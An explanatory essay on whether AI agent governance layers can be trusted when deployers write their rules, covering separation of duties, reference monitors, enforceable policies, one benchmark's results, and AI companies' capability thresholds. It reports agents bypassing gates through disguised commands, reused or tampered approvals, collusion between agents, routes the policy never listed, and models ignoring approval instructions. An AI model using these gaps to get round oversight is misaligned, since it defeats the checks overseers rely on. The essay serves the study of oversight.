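# Can an AI governance layer be trusted when the company that deploys the agent also sets its rules?

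## What a governance layer is and what separation of duties asks of it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as paying invoices, changing files or sending messages, as well as producing text. Its deployer is the organisation that puts it to work, including an AI company that runs its own models internally. Deployers increasingly use a governance layer, which is the software and procedures that examine each action the agent proposes and then allow it, block it or escalate it to a person. The deployer usually writes the layer's rules, operates it, can change it and keeps the record of what it did. Whether people outside the company can trust the layer depends partly on how good the software is and partly on who holds each of these roles.

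For example, a wholesale company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices under the rule that it may not send more than €10,000 to a payee outside an approved list. An invoice for €14,000 arrives from a firm the company has never dealt with. The agent reads the invoice, concludes that it is due and requests a transfer. The governance layer receives the request as a short record with a payee, an account number and an amount. It finds that the payee is not on the list and the amount is over the limit, so it either refuses the transfer or holds it for an employee to review. It would have passed a request for €8,000, or one for an approved payee, straight to the bank.

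A forbidden state is a situation the company wants to rule out, in this case an unapproved payee receiving more than €10,000. The policy is the company's attempt to express this prohibition in rules a machine can apply, and the enforcement point is where the system stops the transfer or lets it through.

Simply telling the agent to follow the rule works badly. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three commercial language models to seek explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then tested each model on 150 cases, running each case five times. Overall, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. The scoring was somewhat harsh, since for at least one model Jing counted an unanswered request for confirmation as permission. The models were also inconsistent, with repeated runs of the same case agreeing only 49% to 71% of the time, depending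 on the model.

So the check has to sit outside the agent. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) describes this division of labour for robots, in which the agent understands and plans the task and a separate layer decides whether, when and how the plan may proceed. The paper draws on older research on multi-agent systems to distinguish regimentation, which blocks a forbidden action before it happens, from sanctioning, which penalises it afterwards. A deployer needs both. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the paper's layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, a good result that still leaves some for people to discover later.

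### Six duties around one rule

Someone has to write the payments rule by setting the €10,000 threshold, deciding who belongs on the list and turning both into policy. Someone has to run the layer, which means keeping the software working, loading the current list and making sure that no transfer bypasses the layer. Someone must be able to change or suspend the rule, because suppliers change and an urgent payment sometimes justifies an override (an authorised exception). Someone has to record what the agent requested and what the layer did. Someone has to check whether the rule held by reading that record and testing the layer. And if €14,000 has gone to a payee who isn't on the list, someone has to punish the breach, or at least attach some consequence to it.

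Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide the work differently, into seven functions of what they call a governance control plane: authority, enforcement, lineage (the traceable chain from data to action), evaluation, observability, budget and breaker, and adaptation. Most of the six duties have a rough counterpart in this list. Punishment has none, which is understandable in a list of what an architecture does, but an operator has little reason to maintain a layer if breaches of it have no consequences for anyone.

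The same six duties can fall to very different people. The table sets out four arrangements for the wholesaler.

| Duty | One team of the deployer | Several departments of the deployer | Outside auditor hired by the deployer | Regulator that writes rules or runs checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Payments team | Risk department | Risk department | Regulator sets a minimum, deployer writes the policy |
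| Running the layer | Payments team | IT department | IT department | IT department |
| Changing or suspending the rule | Payments team | Risk department, with a second signature from finance | Risk department, with a second signature from finance | Deployer, within the regulator's limits |
| Keeping the record | Payments team | Security department | Security department; the auditor reads it | Security department; the regulator can demand it |
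| Checking | Payments team | Internal audit | Outside auditor, alongside internal audit | Regulator, or a body it appoints |
| Punishing a breach | The team's own manager | Senior management or the board | Senior management or the board; the auditor can only report | Regulator or a court |

Real companies mix these arrangements. As the second row shows, the deployer runs the layer in every one. A regulator may write the rule and inspect the result, but the software sits inside the wholesaler's payment system, and the wholesaler's staff hold the administrator passwords.

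Most current proposals concern how duties are split among departments. For regulated finance, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) gives a "first line" of business units ownership of the agents and responsibility for what happens to customers. A second line sets risk policy and challenges the first line's metrics, a third audits the controls independently, and the board is accountable for the policy as a whole. Internal audit may not own changes to the policy, because in the payments case, an auditor who had raised the limit to €20,000 would later be judging her own decision.

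In the more detailed scheme of *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a policy engineer puts a new policy into production only after two other people have signed: an "intent architect", who defines the business objectives and the limits of the agents' autonomy, and a policy auditor. Either of those two can order an immediate restriction alone. Internal audit is told about both kinds of change but doesn't approve them. At the wholesaler, either signatory could cut the limit to €5,000 this afternoon, but raising it would take both signatures. That seems sensible, because raising the limit by mistake may lose the money for good, while cutting it by mistake delays some invoices.

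A company can also divide approvals carefully among its staff but overlook the agent. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes organisations that document and audit who may sign for what, but leave the configuration of their agents to vendor defaults and individual engineers. At the wholesaler, the finance director's signing limits might be fully documented and audited, while the agent's limit is a number somebody typed into a settings file. The framework recommends that a board risk committee, an internal audit function or an external assurance provider independently scrutinise authority over agent design. Any of the three may be enough for the directors. The difference matters more to a bank or a customer, because only the external provider is outside the company, and the company may still choose and pay that provider.

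### Where separation of duties comes from

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both commit a wrong and conceal it. The idea comes from bookkeeping. A clerk who enters suppliers in the ledger and also signs the cheques can pay an invented supplier and record the payment as stationery. If a colleague keeps the ledger, the clerk can hide the fraud only if the colleague helps or fails to notice. Jing points out that the practice is centuries older than computing, and the paper's own scheme is based on imperial China, where one department drafted, another reviewed and a third executed.

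In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder applied a closely related idea to computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They included "separation of privilege" among their design principles and credited Roger Needham with the observation that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. The keys can go to different programs, people or organisations, so one accident or one dishonest keyholder is not enough to open the lock. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the launching of nuclear weapons.

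The same paper contains a warning that applies to any governance layer. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one must check whether O'Hara is on the access list, can edit that list, can edit the list of people who may edit it, and so on. Similarly, a rule against paying unknown firms does not bind the wholesaler's payments manager if she can add a firm to the approved list.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied bookkeeping's separation of duties to computing. They argued that military security was mostly about secrecy, whereas businesses worried first about fraud and error in their data. They made it a rule that whoever certifies a procedure for changing data may not also execute it. Their paper prompted a three-day workshop at Bentley College in Massachusetts that October. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop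 on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, issued by NIST, the US standards agency, describes the meeting as a foundation for a model of information integrity.

The principle is now control AC-5 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access rights that support the separation. The discussion of the control adds that staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. For the wholesaler, that means the person who can edit the approved list should have no power over the log of edits. However, AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to list, so a deployer could satisfy the wording with a fairly modest separation.

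Software can enforce the separation directly. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for controlling which documents an AI agent may draw on, has a "governed" mode in which the person who writes a version cannot publish it, even with reviewer's rights. The check is in the interface that every program must use to change a document's status, so a tampered screen or app does not bypass it. In the ungoverned mode, one person can write and publish in a single step. As in O'Hara's case, anyone who can switch the system between modes can therefore suspend the separation.

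Separation of duties assumes that the separated parties don't collude. NIST says it reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". If the clerk and the ledger-keeper agree to share the money, the arrangement fails. Collusion can also happen without a conspiracy, because two departments that report to the same executive may both understand what she would like to hear. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) has this problem in its design for an organisation staffed by agents. The design puts record-keeping under a different executive agent from the one responsible for the daily work, so that the agents under observation don't control the evidence about them. But both executives are under one chief executive agent, whose instructions reach the workers and the record-keepers alike.

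Agents may also collude in ways that people cannot. Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other". If the wholesaler had one agent prepare payments and another approve them, the approval would add little once the first agent could instruct the second. Jing's experiments exclude collusion between agents, so they provide no estimate of how often this would happen.

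### A motive to let the rule fail, and shared error

Outsiders have two different reasons to be wary of the wholesaler's layer. One is that the company may want the rule to fail. Suppose a new supplier threatens to sell the stock elsewhere unless it gets €40,000 by five o'clock. The risk department has gone home, and the payments manager switches the rule off for ten minutes. She isn't stealing anything, but the company bears the whole cost when the layer holds up a good payment, while someone else may bear part of the loss from a bad one, such as a customer whose refund went to the wrong account. After a breach, the company also has a motive to keep it quiet.

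The other reason is shared error, a mistake that rule-writer and checker both make because they have the same assumptions or information. Suppose the policy compares each transfer with the €10,000 limit. An unapproved firm sends two invoices for €7,000 each, the agent pays both, and the firm now has €14,000. This is the forbidden state, yet the layer followed its policy exactly and the record shows two permitted payments. An internal auditor who tests the layer against the written policy will find nothing wrong, and neither will an outside auditor who runs the same test, however honest or well paid.

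Most of the benefit of adding a checker comes from the checker making different mistakes from the rule-writer. Suppose the rule-writer overlooks a dangerous case with probability p and the checker misses it with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability pq, so with p = q = 0.1, one dangerous case in a hundred gets past both. If their mistakes have correlation ρ, the probability is pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)), which for the same values is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 cases in a hundred get through. At a correlation of 1, ten get through, the same as with no checker. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows ρ for a real pair of departments.

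Jing offers a small piece of evidence that running a system can reveal defects that a design review misses. The paper's governance layer had four defects. Design review found none of them, and Jing found all four by running a benchmark of 313 cases against the working system. One defect left an approval valid after use, so an agent could present it again. In a payments system, an agent could use a manager's approval of one €14,000 transfer to make the transfer twice. Another defect was a programming fault that made the layer refuse actions, which looked like healthy strictness. Because Jing is the sole author, the evidence compares reading a design with running it and doesn't show how an outside reviewer would have done.

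The two problems call for different remedies. Moving the checks to an organisation with no stake in the wholesaler's sales weakens the motive to overlook a breach. It does much less about shared error, unless that organisation also brings other information or another way of testing. An engineer inside the company who attacks the layer with test invoices might well discover the two-invoice trick, but her manager may still have a motive to ignore it in the last week of the quarter.

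### The deployer's trust and the outsider's

The wholesaler's directors can have fairly good grounds to trust their layer. They can read the policy, send test payments through the layer, ask who used an override last month and dismiss anyone who gives a false answer. Separation of duties was made for people in their position, since it protects the owner of a business against the clerk. AC-5 likewise helps an organisation guard against abuse by its own staff.

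A bank, a customer or a public authority worries instead about the owner. To these outsiders, the risk department, the IT department and internal audit are one party with one set of accounts. Dividing duties among them guards against a rogue employee far better than against a decision by the company. Technical safeguards often have the same limit. Jing assumes that the adversary is the agent, or an attacker who has taken it over, and keeps the gate, the policy file and the log where the agent cannot write to them. Under that assumption the design offers real protection, but the deployer can still write to all three.

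The wholesaler may be honest and its layer excellent, but a dishonest deployer could show an outsider the same policy document and the same clean test report. *The Authority Resolution Framework* predicts that regulators and auditors will ask who had the authority for a decision, and whether that authority was properly constituted, documented and current when the agent acted. To answer those questions about a single €14,000 payment, an outsider would need to know that the written policy was in force that day, that nobody had suspended the rule, and that the transfer passed through the layer. They would also need to know that the log was complete and that whoever checked it was free to report a bad result. The directors can find this out by asking their own staff, but outsiders need evidence that the company could not have arranged by itself.

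## How the layer enforces a rule and what that guarantees

Some of that evidence concerns how the layer enforces rules. Even an outsider who trusted everyone at the wholesaler would need to know which payments the layer can stop and which it lets through when it works as designed.

### One payment, step by step

To pay the €14,000 invoice, the agent must first propose the payment in a form the layer can check. Jing tested two forms. In one, the agent sends a command as free text, and the layer must work out what the command would do. In the other, the agent fills in a structured record, with an operation from a fixed vocabulary and a separate field for each detail, so the layer has nothing to interpret. The structured form suits payments well because the rule depends on so few details.

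The layer compares the record with the policy and returns a verdict, which in Jing's layer is allow, deny or ask. "Ask" requires a person to approve the action on the spot, and it becomes a refusal if nobody answers in time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that the layer also be able to pause, escalate, modify, defer or roll back an action, or narrow the agent's authority. With these options, the wholesaler's layer could defer the transfer until someone has telephoned the supplier, which may be more useful than refusing it outright.

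An agent that holds the password to the bank's payment interface can ignore the layer's verdict and pay anyway. In Jing's design, a separate program called the executor holds the privileges instead, and it acts only after checking the approval again. Each approval works once and carries a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content the layer approved. If the account number changes after a manager has signed, the fingerprint no longer matches and the executor rejects the payment. When Jing added this second check, the layer blocked 90.3% of tampering after approval, up from 61.3%.

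The executor then sends the transfer, and the log receives entries for the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing of the case.

The layer checks the payment at one moment, but circumstances can change once an action is under way. Qin and colleagues compared their robot layer with five alternatives and found that all the methods with any governance filtered actions equally well before execution. During execution, their layer detected 61.3% of the violations that arose, while the alternatives detected none, and it cut the rate at which robots carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. Unlike a robot's movement, a bank transfer often can't be stopped halfway. Tallam makes the same point about email, which nobody can unsend, so rolling back works only when another action can compensate for the first. For payments, most of the protection has to come before the money leaves.

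### Three requirements from 1972

The standard test for such a mechanism comes from a study for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried that a user with a legitimate account might write programs to access more than he was allowed to see. An agent inside a company's systems is in a similar position because it has a legitimate account and composes its own actions.

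Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building secure computer systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a list of authorised uses whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program. Anderson required that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

"Always invoked" means that no payment reaches the bank by another route. If the wholesaler keeps an older payment tool running outside the layer and the agent can start it, the €10,000 rule covers only some of the company's payments. Anderson added that any program for which the checks are suspended becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. The same reasoning seems to apply to people, so a payments manager who can switch the layer off is part of the mechanism and has to be assessed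 along with it.

The platform that runs the agent determines how much a layer can inspect. Tallam identifies seven points at which a layer could intervene, from forming a plan to writing the record. Every platform exposes the point where the agent commits to an action, but few expose the plan. The wholesaler could therefore check every transfer without examining the plan behind it.

To be tamper-proof, a layer must at least prevent the agent from editing the policy, the approved list or the layer's code. This protection depends on the surrounding system, including the operating system's sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and operations. When Jing first tried to run the attacks with the sandbox switched off, two of them reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. An alarm detected the change, and Jing restored the file. A layer should also refuse actions when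 part of it is broken, because one that allows everything when its policy file is missing offers little protection. Jing deliberately broke the layer in 32 test cases, and it failed safely in 87.5% of them.

Anderson illustrated the size requirement with GCOS III, an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions for Honeywell computers. Nobody could analyse that much code completely, so nobody could certify it. Hiring people to attack the system could reveal flaws, but a failed attack didn't show that the system was secure. Jing's layer has 1,635 lines of code and a policy of 17 rules, which a competent reviewer could read in a few days. But the layer depends on a sandbox and an operating system that the reviewer would also have to trust.

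The requirement also counts against using a second language model as the judge. No one can test a model's answers exhaustively, and in Jing's experiment the same model often gave different answers about the same case. Jing suggests that a model might one day help with questions of context while fixed rules decide anything the policy can enumerate, but has not tested the combination.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

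A mechanism could meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still be unable to enforce a particular rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. Such a monitor has a record of the steps taken so far, but no information about future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances. At each step, it either accepts the action or stops the program.

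As *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) summarises the result, the rules such a monitor can enforce are exactly the safety properties. A safety property is a rule of the form "this never happens", where any violation occurs at some definite step and nothing later can undo it. Write an execution as a sequence of steps σ = s₁s₂s₃… and its first n steps as σ[1..n]. A rule is a safety property if there is a test P on finite histories such that

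σ obeys the rule if and only if P(σ[1..n]) holds for every n.

The monitor applies P to the history plus the proposed step, and blocks the step if the test would fail.

A limit on single payments is a simple case because P depends only on the latest step. But P can use the whole history, so it can also handle the unapproved firm that sends two invoices for €7,000 each. Let T be the total already sent to that firm. The layer allows a new payment a only if T + a ≤ 10,000. The first invoice passes because 0 + 7,000 is below the limit, and the second fails because 7,000 + 7,000 is above it. Schneider specified such rules with automata, machines that carry a state from one step to the next. Here the state is the running total. The two-invoice problem therefore arose because the wholesaler limited single payments when it cared about totals, not because monitors can't enforce a limit on totals.

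Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many of the violations companies care about depend on the sequence of an agent's actions. Reading a customer database is not wrong by itself, and neither is sending an email outside the company, but an agent that does the first and then the second may have leaked the database. Ordinary access control can't detect this sequence because it grants or withholds each permission without regard to the agent's earlier actions. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes the sequence less likely but doesn't check for it.

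Their alternative is a policy function with four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation. The organisation's state matters when several agents work side by side. In one of their examples, a bank keeps its advisory and trading businesses apart. An advisory agent that has seen confidential deal data delegates a task to a trading agent, and information crosses the barrier although neither agent has broken a rule. Similarly, if the wholesaler ran two payment agents and each kept a separate total, each could send the unapproved firm €7,000, so the layer has to keep one total for both.

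The function outputs a probability of violation, which the company must compare with a threshold. This guarantee is weaker than Schneider's because the layer enforces a ceiling on estimated risk, and the estimate may be wrong. Kaptein and colleagues list the calibration of these risks as an open problem, and their paper is conceptual, with no experiments.

Tracking history doesn't seem prohibitively slow. Tallam built the part of the five-plane architecture that makes decisions and ran it with simulated agents and enforcement. It took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds per decision on average. When Tallam replayed a confidential read followed by an external message, the program narrowed the agent's authority as intended. Searching a long log can take longer. In Jing's system, finding a recent approval among 50,000 entries took about 164 milliseconds, but a redesign cut that to under one millisecond.

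The layer still cannot enforce some rules. "Every valid invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happen. The company might still pay an invoice tomorrow, however long it has waited, so no finite history proves a breach, and blocking actions can't produce a payment anyway. The layer also cannot enforce "The agent would have treated this supplier the same if its owner were of another nationality", because the monitor records only what happened, not what would have happened with a different owner.

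Later researchers gave monitors more power. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes edit automata, which can alter a sequence of actions as well as stop it, so they can enforce some liveness properties. For the wholesaler, this would mean a layer that initiates payments itself, and someone would then have to check the layer's payments too.

Other work narrowed the class of policies that a monitor can enforce. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a rule that the company must pay within 30 days is broken by the passing of time, which the layer can observe but can't prevent. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected the original theory, whose formal class included some policies that no monitor can enforce. A policy must therefore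 be a safety property to be enforced this way, but some safety properties still can't be.

According to the theory, no sequence of payments will break the written payments rule if every transfer passes through the layer, nobody has altered the layer, and the layer's code applies the test correctly to a complete history.

### How well one layer performed

Jing's September 2026 preprint gives an idea of how far a working layer falls short of this ideal. Its benchmark has 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attempts to tamper with an approval, and 32 deliberate faults. Jing fixed the cases in advance and ran them against eight variants of the system, from no protection to the complete layer inside a sandbox.

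The main figures cover 117 disguised attempts, after Jing excluded five that could not have run on any system. The table shows four of the eight variants.

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple rule-based gate | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full layer without sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full layer with sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A good part of the fall from 98.3% to 7.7% has little to do with separating duties. Adding the sandbox alone took the rate from 30.8% to 7.7%. Jing acknowledges this and warns against crediting the architecture with the operating system's effect.

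The 7.7% figure is nine successes in 117, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1% to 14.0%, and it comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing then ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that could be evaluated (7.6%) took effect. The similar percentages don't confirm the model's predictions, because none of those five were attacks predicted to succeed. In a separate comparison of 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off, 45 were refused with it on and executed with it off, and none showed the reverse. Together, these results are much better evidence that the sandbox makes a difference than that the 7.7% figure is accurate.

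The deployed layer did worse on the openly dangerous operations, with a reported false-allow rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 cases. This may be partly because Jing again counted requests for human approval as permission. The rate could be lower if an attentive person answered those requests.

The layer also refused six of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The rules allowed all of them, but the sandbox let the agent write to fewer places than the rules did, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed at execution. At the wholesaler, a similar rate would block about one good invoice in nine. The payments team would probably complain within a week, and someone would have to decide whether to fix the mismatch or loosen the layer.

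Instructions alone did far worse than the layer. When Jing only told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to seek approval, the three models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. They let through 89.8% to 100% of the disguised attempts, depending on the model. Jing tested them on a smaller sample than the one used for the layer, so the comparison isn't exact, but a difference in samples is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points.

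Jing has submitted the paper to the IEEE, an engineering society, but it has not yet been peer reviewed. One person built the layer, wrote the attacks and scored the results, all on one Windows computer. The test cases involve files and commands, so the percentages may not apply to payments. A test by someone who would gain from breaking the layer would be much stronger evidence.

### Whom the designs treat as the attacker

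Every figure in that experiment depends on Jing's assumption that the attacker is the agent and never the deployer. Jing seals digests of the gate and the policy where the agent can't reach them, so any later change is detectable. But the deployer could change the policy and seal a new digest.

AgentBound, a framework by Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds the same assumption into its definition of an attack. An attack with action a succeeds when

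R(a) = valid and a ∉ I,

where R is the ordinary permission check at the site where the agent acts, and I is the set of actions the agent's owner intends. Suppose the wholesaler's management wants to send €40,000 to an unapproved firm before five o'clock. The payment then belongs to I, so by definition there is no attack, whatever happens to the customer whose money it was. The framework also assumes that the owner's signing keys are safe and that the service making the decisions is trustworthy.

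AgentBound gives an outsider some say. It checks an action against the owner's rules, the agent's delegated permissions, and a "site action contract", which describes what the action does at the receiving end and whether anyone can reverse it. It then applies the strictest verdict. A bank could in principle use its contract to require a review of large transfers to new payees, and the wholesaler's own rules could not override it. But the bank would still depend on the central service to apply the contract faithfully. Kaul and colleagues have published no test results yet, and they leave arrangements involving several parties, including regulators, for future work.

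Tallam's five-plane architecture has the broadest list of adversaries. It includes malicious users, hostile documents, compromised tools, rogue agents and insiders who misuse legitimate authority, so it might well cover a payments manager acting on her own. It does not cover compromise of the "reasoning plane", the component that decides whether an action may proceed. Tallam puts this component inside the trust boundary and accepts that its compromise would be catastrophic.

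An auditor might detect such a compromise by rerunning the recorded decisions and looking for any that don't follow from the recorded policy. This works only if whatever protects the records lies outside the reasoning plane. It would also miss the simplest case, in which management changes the policy itself. If management raises the limit to €50,000 in the morning and the agent pays €40,000 in the afternoon, the rerun reproduces the decision.

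The assumption dates back to the reference monitor. Anderson's mechanism enforces authorisations that come from "an external authority", which for the Air Force meant the military's own classification rules. The authority was external to the program and its user, but it belonged to the organisation that owned the computer. That made sense for the Air Force, which was protecting its own secrets, and it makes sense for a company that wants to control its agent. But a bank can't treat 7.7% as an estimate of what gets through when the company itself wants the payment made.

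### Harm that isn't on the list

Even if the deployer is honest, the layer can only enforce the policy it has. The AgentBound paper acknowledges that the system's value depends entirely on the quality of the rules.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 equally harmful attempts, and the policy forbids 900 of them. Nobody thought to list the other 100, so the layer lets them all through. If 7.7% of the listed attempts also get past the layer, that adds about 69, for a total of 169. Completing the list without improving enforcement would reduce the total to 77, while perfectly enforcing the existing list would reduce it only to 100.

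More generally, if the list covers a share c of N harmful attempts and the layer misses a share m of the listed ones, the number that succeed is

N(cm + 1 − c).

If enforcement were perfect (m = 0), N(1 − c) harmful actions would still get through, and if the list were complete (c = 1), Nm would. The list is therefore the bigger problem whenever the unlisted share is larger than the miss rate. With m at 7.7%, this holds for any list that covers less than 92.3% of harmful attempts. At 99% coverage the total falls to about 86, of which about 76 come from faulty enforcement. At 60% it rises to about 446, of which 400 are actions that are not on the list.

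Only the 7.7% comes from an experiment, and Jing measured it on disguised computer commands. Nobody knows c for a real company, since measuring it would require identifying every harm the policy omits. The calculation also counts every harmful action equally, although one unlisted transfer of €2 million could do more harm than all the others combined. Finally, it assumes that the layer permits whatever the policy doesn't forbid. A layer that blocked everything without express permission would stop the 100 unlisted attempts, but it would also block any legitimate task the rule-writer forgot to permit.

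The proportions probably wouldn't stay fixed either. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push an agent towards paths that nobody anticipated. If the layer keeps blocking one way of getting an invoice paid, an agent still trying to finish the job may find another that the policy doesn't cover. A list that covered 90% of harmful attempts when the wholesaler switched the layer on could cover a smaller share a few months later, even if nobody had changed the list.

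## Who writes the list of forbidden states

Some gaps in a policy are oversights, but others benefit the person who wrote it. The layer enforces weak rules in the same way as strong ones, so whoever writes the rules can make it permissive without changing its code. A bank that inspected only the wholesaler's software would not notice the weak rules.

### Four ways to weaken the payments rule

The simplest way for a company to weaken the layer is to leave a state off the list of forbidden states. The wholesaler's rule covers payments to unapproved firms, but not changes to an approved firm's details. A fraudster writes in the name of an approved supplier and asks the wholesaler to use a new bank account. The agent updates the supplier's record and sends €60,000 to the fraudster, and the layer allows the transfer because the payee is approved. A line in the policy that holds the first payment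 to any changed account would prevent this, but someone reading the policy is unlikely to notice that the line is missing.

A rule-writer can also set the limit high, and may do so quite honestly. Say that holding a payment costs the company h in staff time and annoyed suppliers, that a payment of size x to an unknown firm is fraudulent with probability p, and that a review catches every fraud. If the company bears a share s of the loss, it gains from holding the payment only when spx > h. The limit that suits it is therefore

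x* = h/(sp).

With h = €50 and p = 0.5%, a company that bears the whole loss would set the limit at €10,000. A company that bears only a fifth of it, because customers or an insurer cover the rest, would set the limit at €50,000. The second company calculates correctly, but its customers would have preferred the lower limit.

The wholesaler's definitions can make the rule ineffective even if the €10,000 limit stays the same. If the policy counts any firm the wholesaler has paid before as approved, the agent can pay an unknown firm €50 and send it the €14,000 the next morning. If "payment" means only a bank transfer, the agent can pay the same invoice by company card. A customer who reads that the wholesaler never pays an unapproved firm more than €10,000 will probably assume that these words have their ordinary meanings.

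Someone also has to decide how to measure payments. A limit on the running total sent to each unapproved firm catches the two invoices for €7,000, but its effect depends on when the count restarts. If it restarts every midnight, a firm can receive €9,900 a day, or about €2.5 million over 250 working days, without any payment being blocked. The choice of test invoices matters too. A report that the layer stopped all 200 of them is weak evidence that the layer works if every one was a plain request for €14,000.

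An outsider can spot a high limit fairly easily because it is a number in the policy, but the midnight restart may appear only in a settings file.

### Thresholds that AI companies write for themselves

The companies that build the most capable models make the same choices with much more at stake. Their safety policies use capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the protections required once a model can do it. The forbidden state is a model that has crossed a threshold without the required protections.

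Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one for automated research. Since a rewrite in February 2026, some of the protections tied to these thresholds are recommendations to the whole industry rather than promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development.

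All four ways of weakening the payments rule have counterparts in these documents, though usually with a published reason. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in the 2025 version. A capability now qualifies only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, and it handles the risk through usage rules and monitoring.

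In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that persuasion needs a response from society as a whole but didn't think this excused OpenAI. The company's old Critical threshold had described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI did announce that it was removing persuasion, so critics could at least object. The requirement that a risk be measurable seems more troubling, because it keeps the least understood harms off the main list. OpenAI puts some of them in a separate research category with weaker commitments.

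Both companies try to set the threshold at the point where AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's requires either models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly comes from automation. Ignoring the companies' different baselines, a tripling of the rate of progress would meet Anthropic's speed criterion but not OpenAI's. But OpenAI says it will halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic promises no unconditional halt. Comparing the numbers alone can mislead, because a high threshold with a severe consequence may be as strict as a low one with a mild consequence.

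Anthropic's definition of that doubling shows how much can depend on the wording. Its policy gives the example of a baseline in which better algorithms and more computing power together multiply effective computing power by 9 each year. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition so that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to a factor of 3 a year without AI, and AI keeps it at 9, the revised definition doesn't count this, even though AI has doubled the rate, since two years at 3 also make 9.

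Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. This argument is reasonable, and observed progress is easier to check than a guess about progress without AI. But the revision also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model past this threshold, although the company's oversight trust can request a review at any time. Anthropic's own definition therefore helps determine when outside review is compulsory.

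In an earlier change, made in May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers didn't depend on theft. The argument may well be right, but the public and employees outside the security team can't easily test it.

### Choosing the measure

Even a precise threshold depends on the test used to check it. A capability test records what the testers got out of a model, which may be less than a determined user could. Anthropic (2026) discloses in its log of policy changes that some of its evaluations under the first version of the policy lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. OpenAI's framework treats any single test as a lower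 bound on capability and calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse. Both companies leave room for judgement in the final decision. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

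A shared numerical measure might leave less room for judgement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, the company proposes common thresholds for all developers, based on perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text consists of N fragments, and the model gave the i-th fragment probability pᵢ before seeing it, then

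perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

and a lower score means better prediction.

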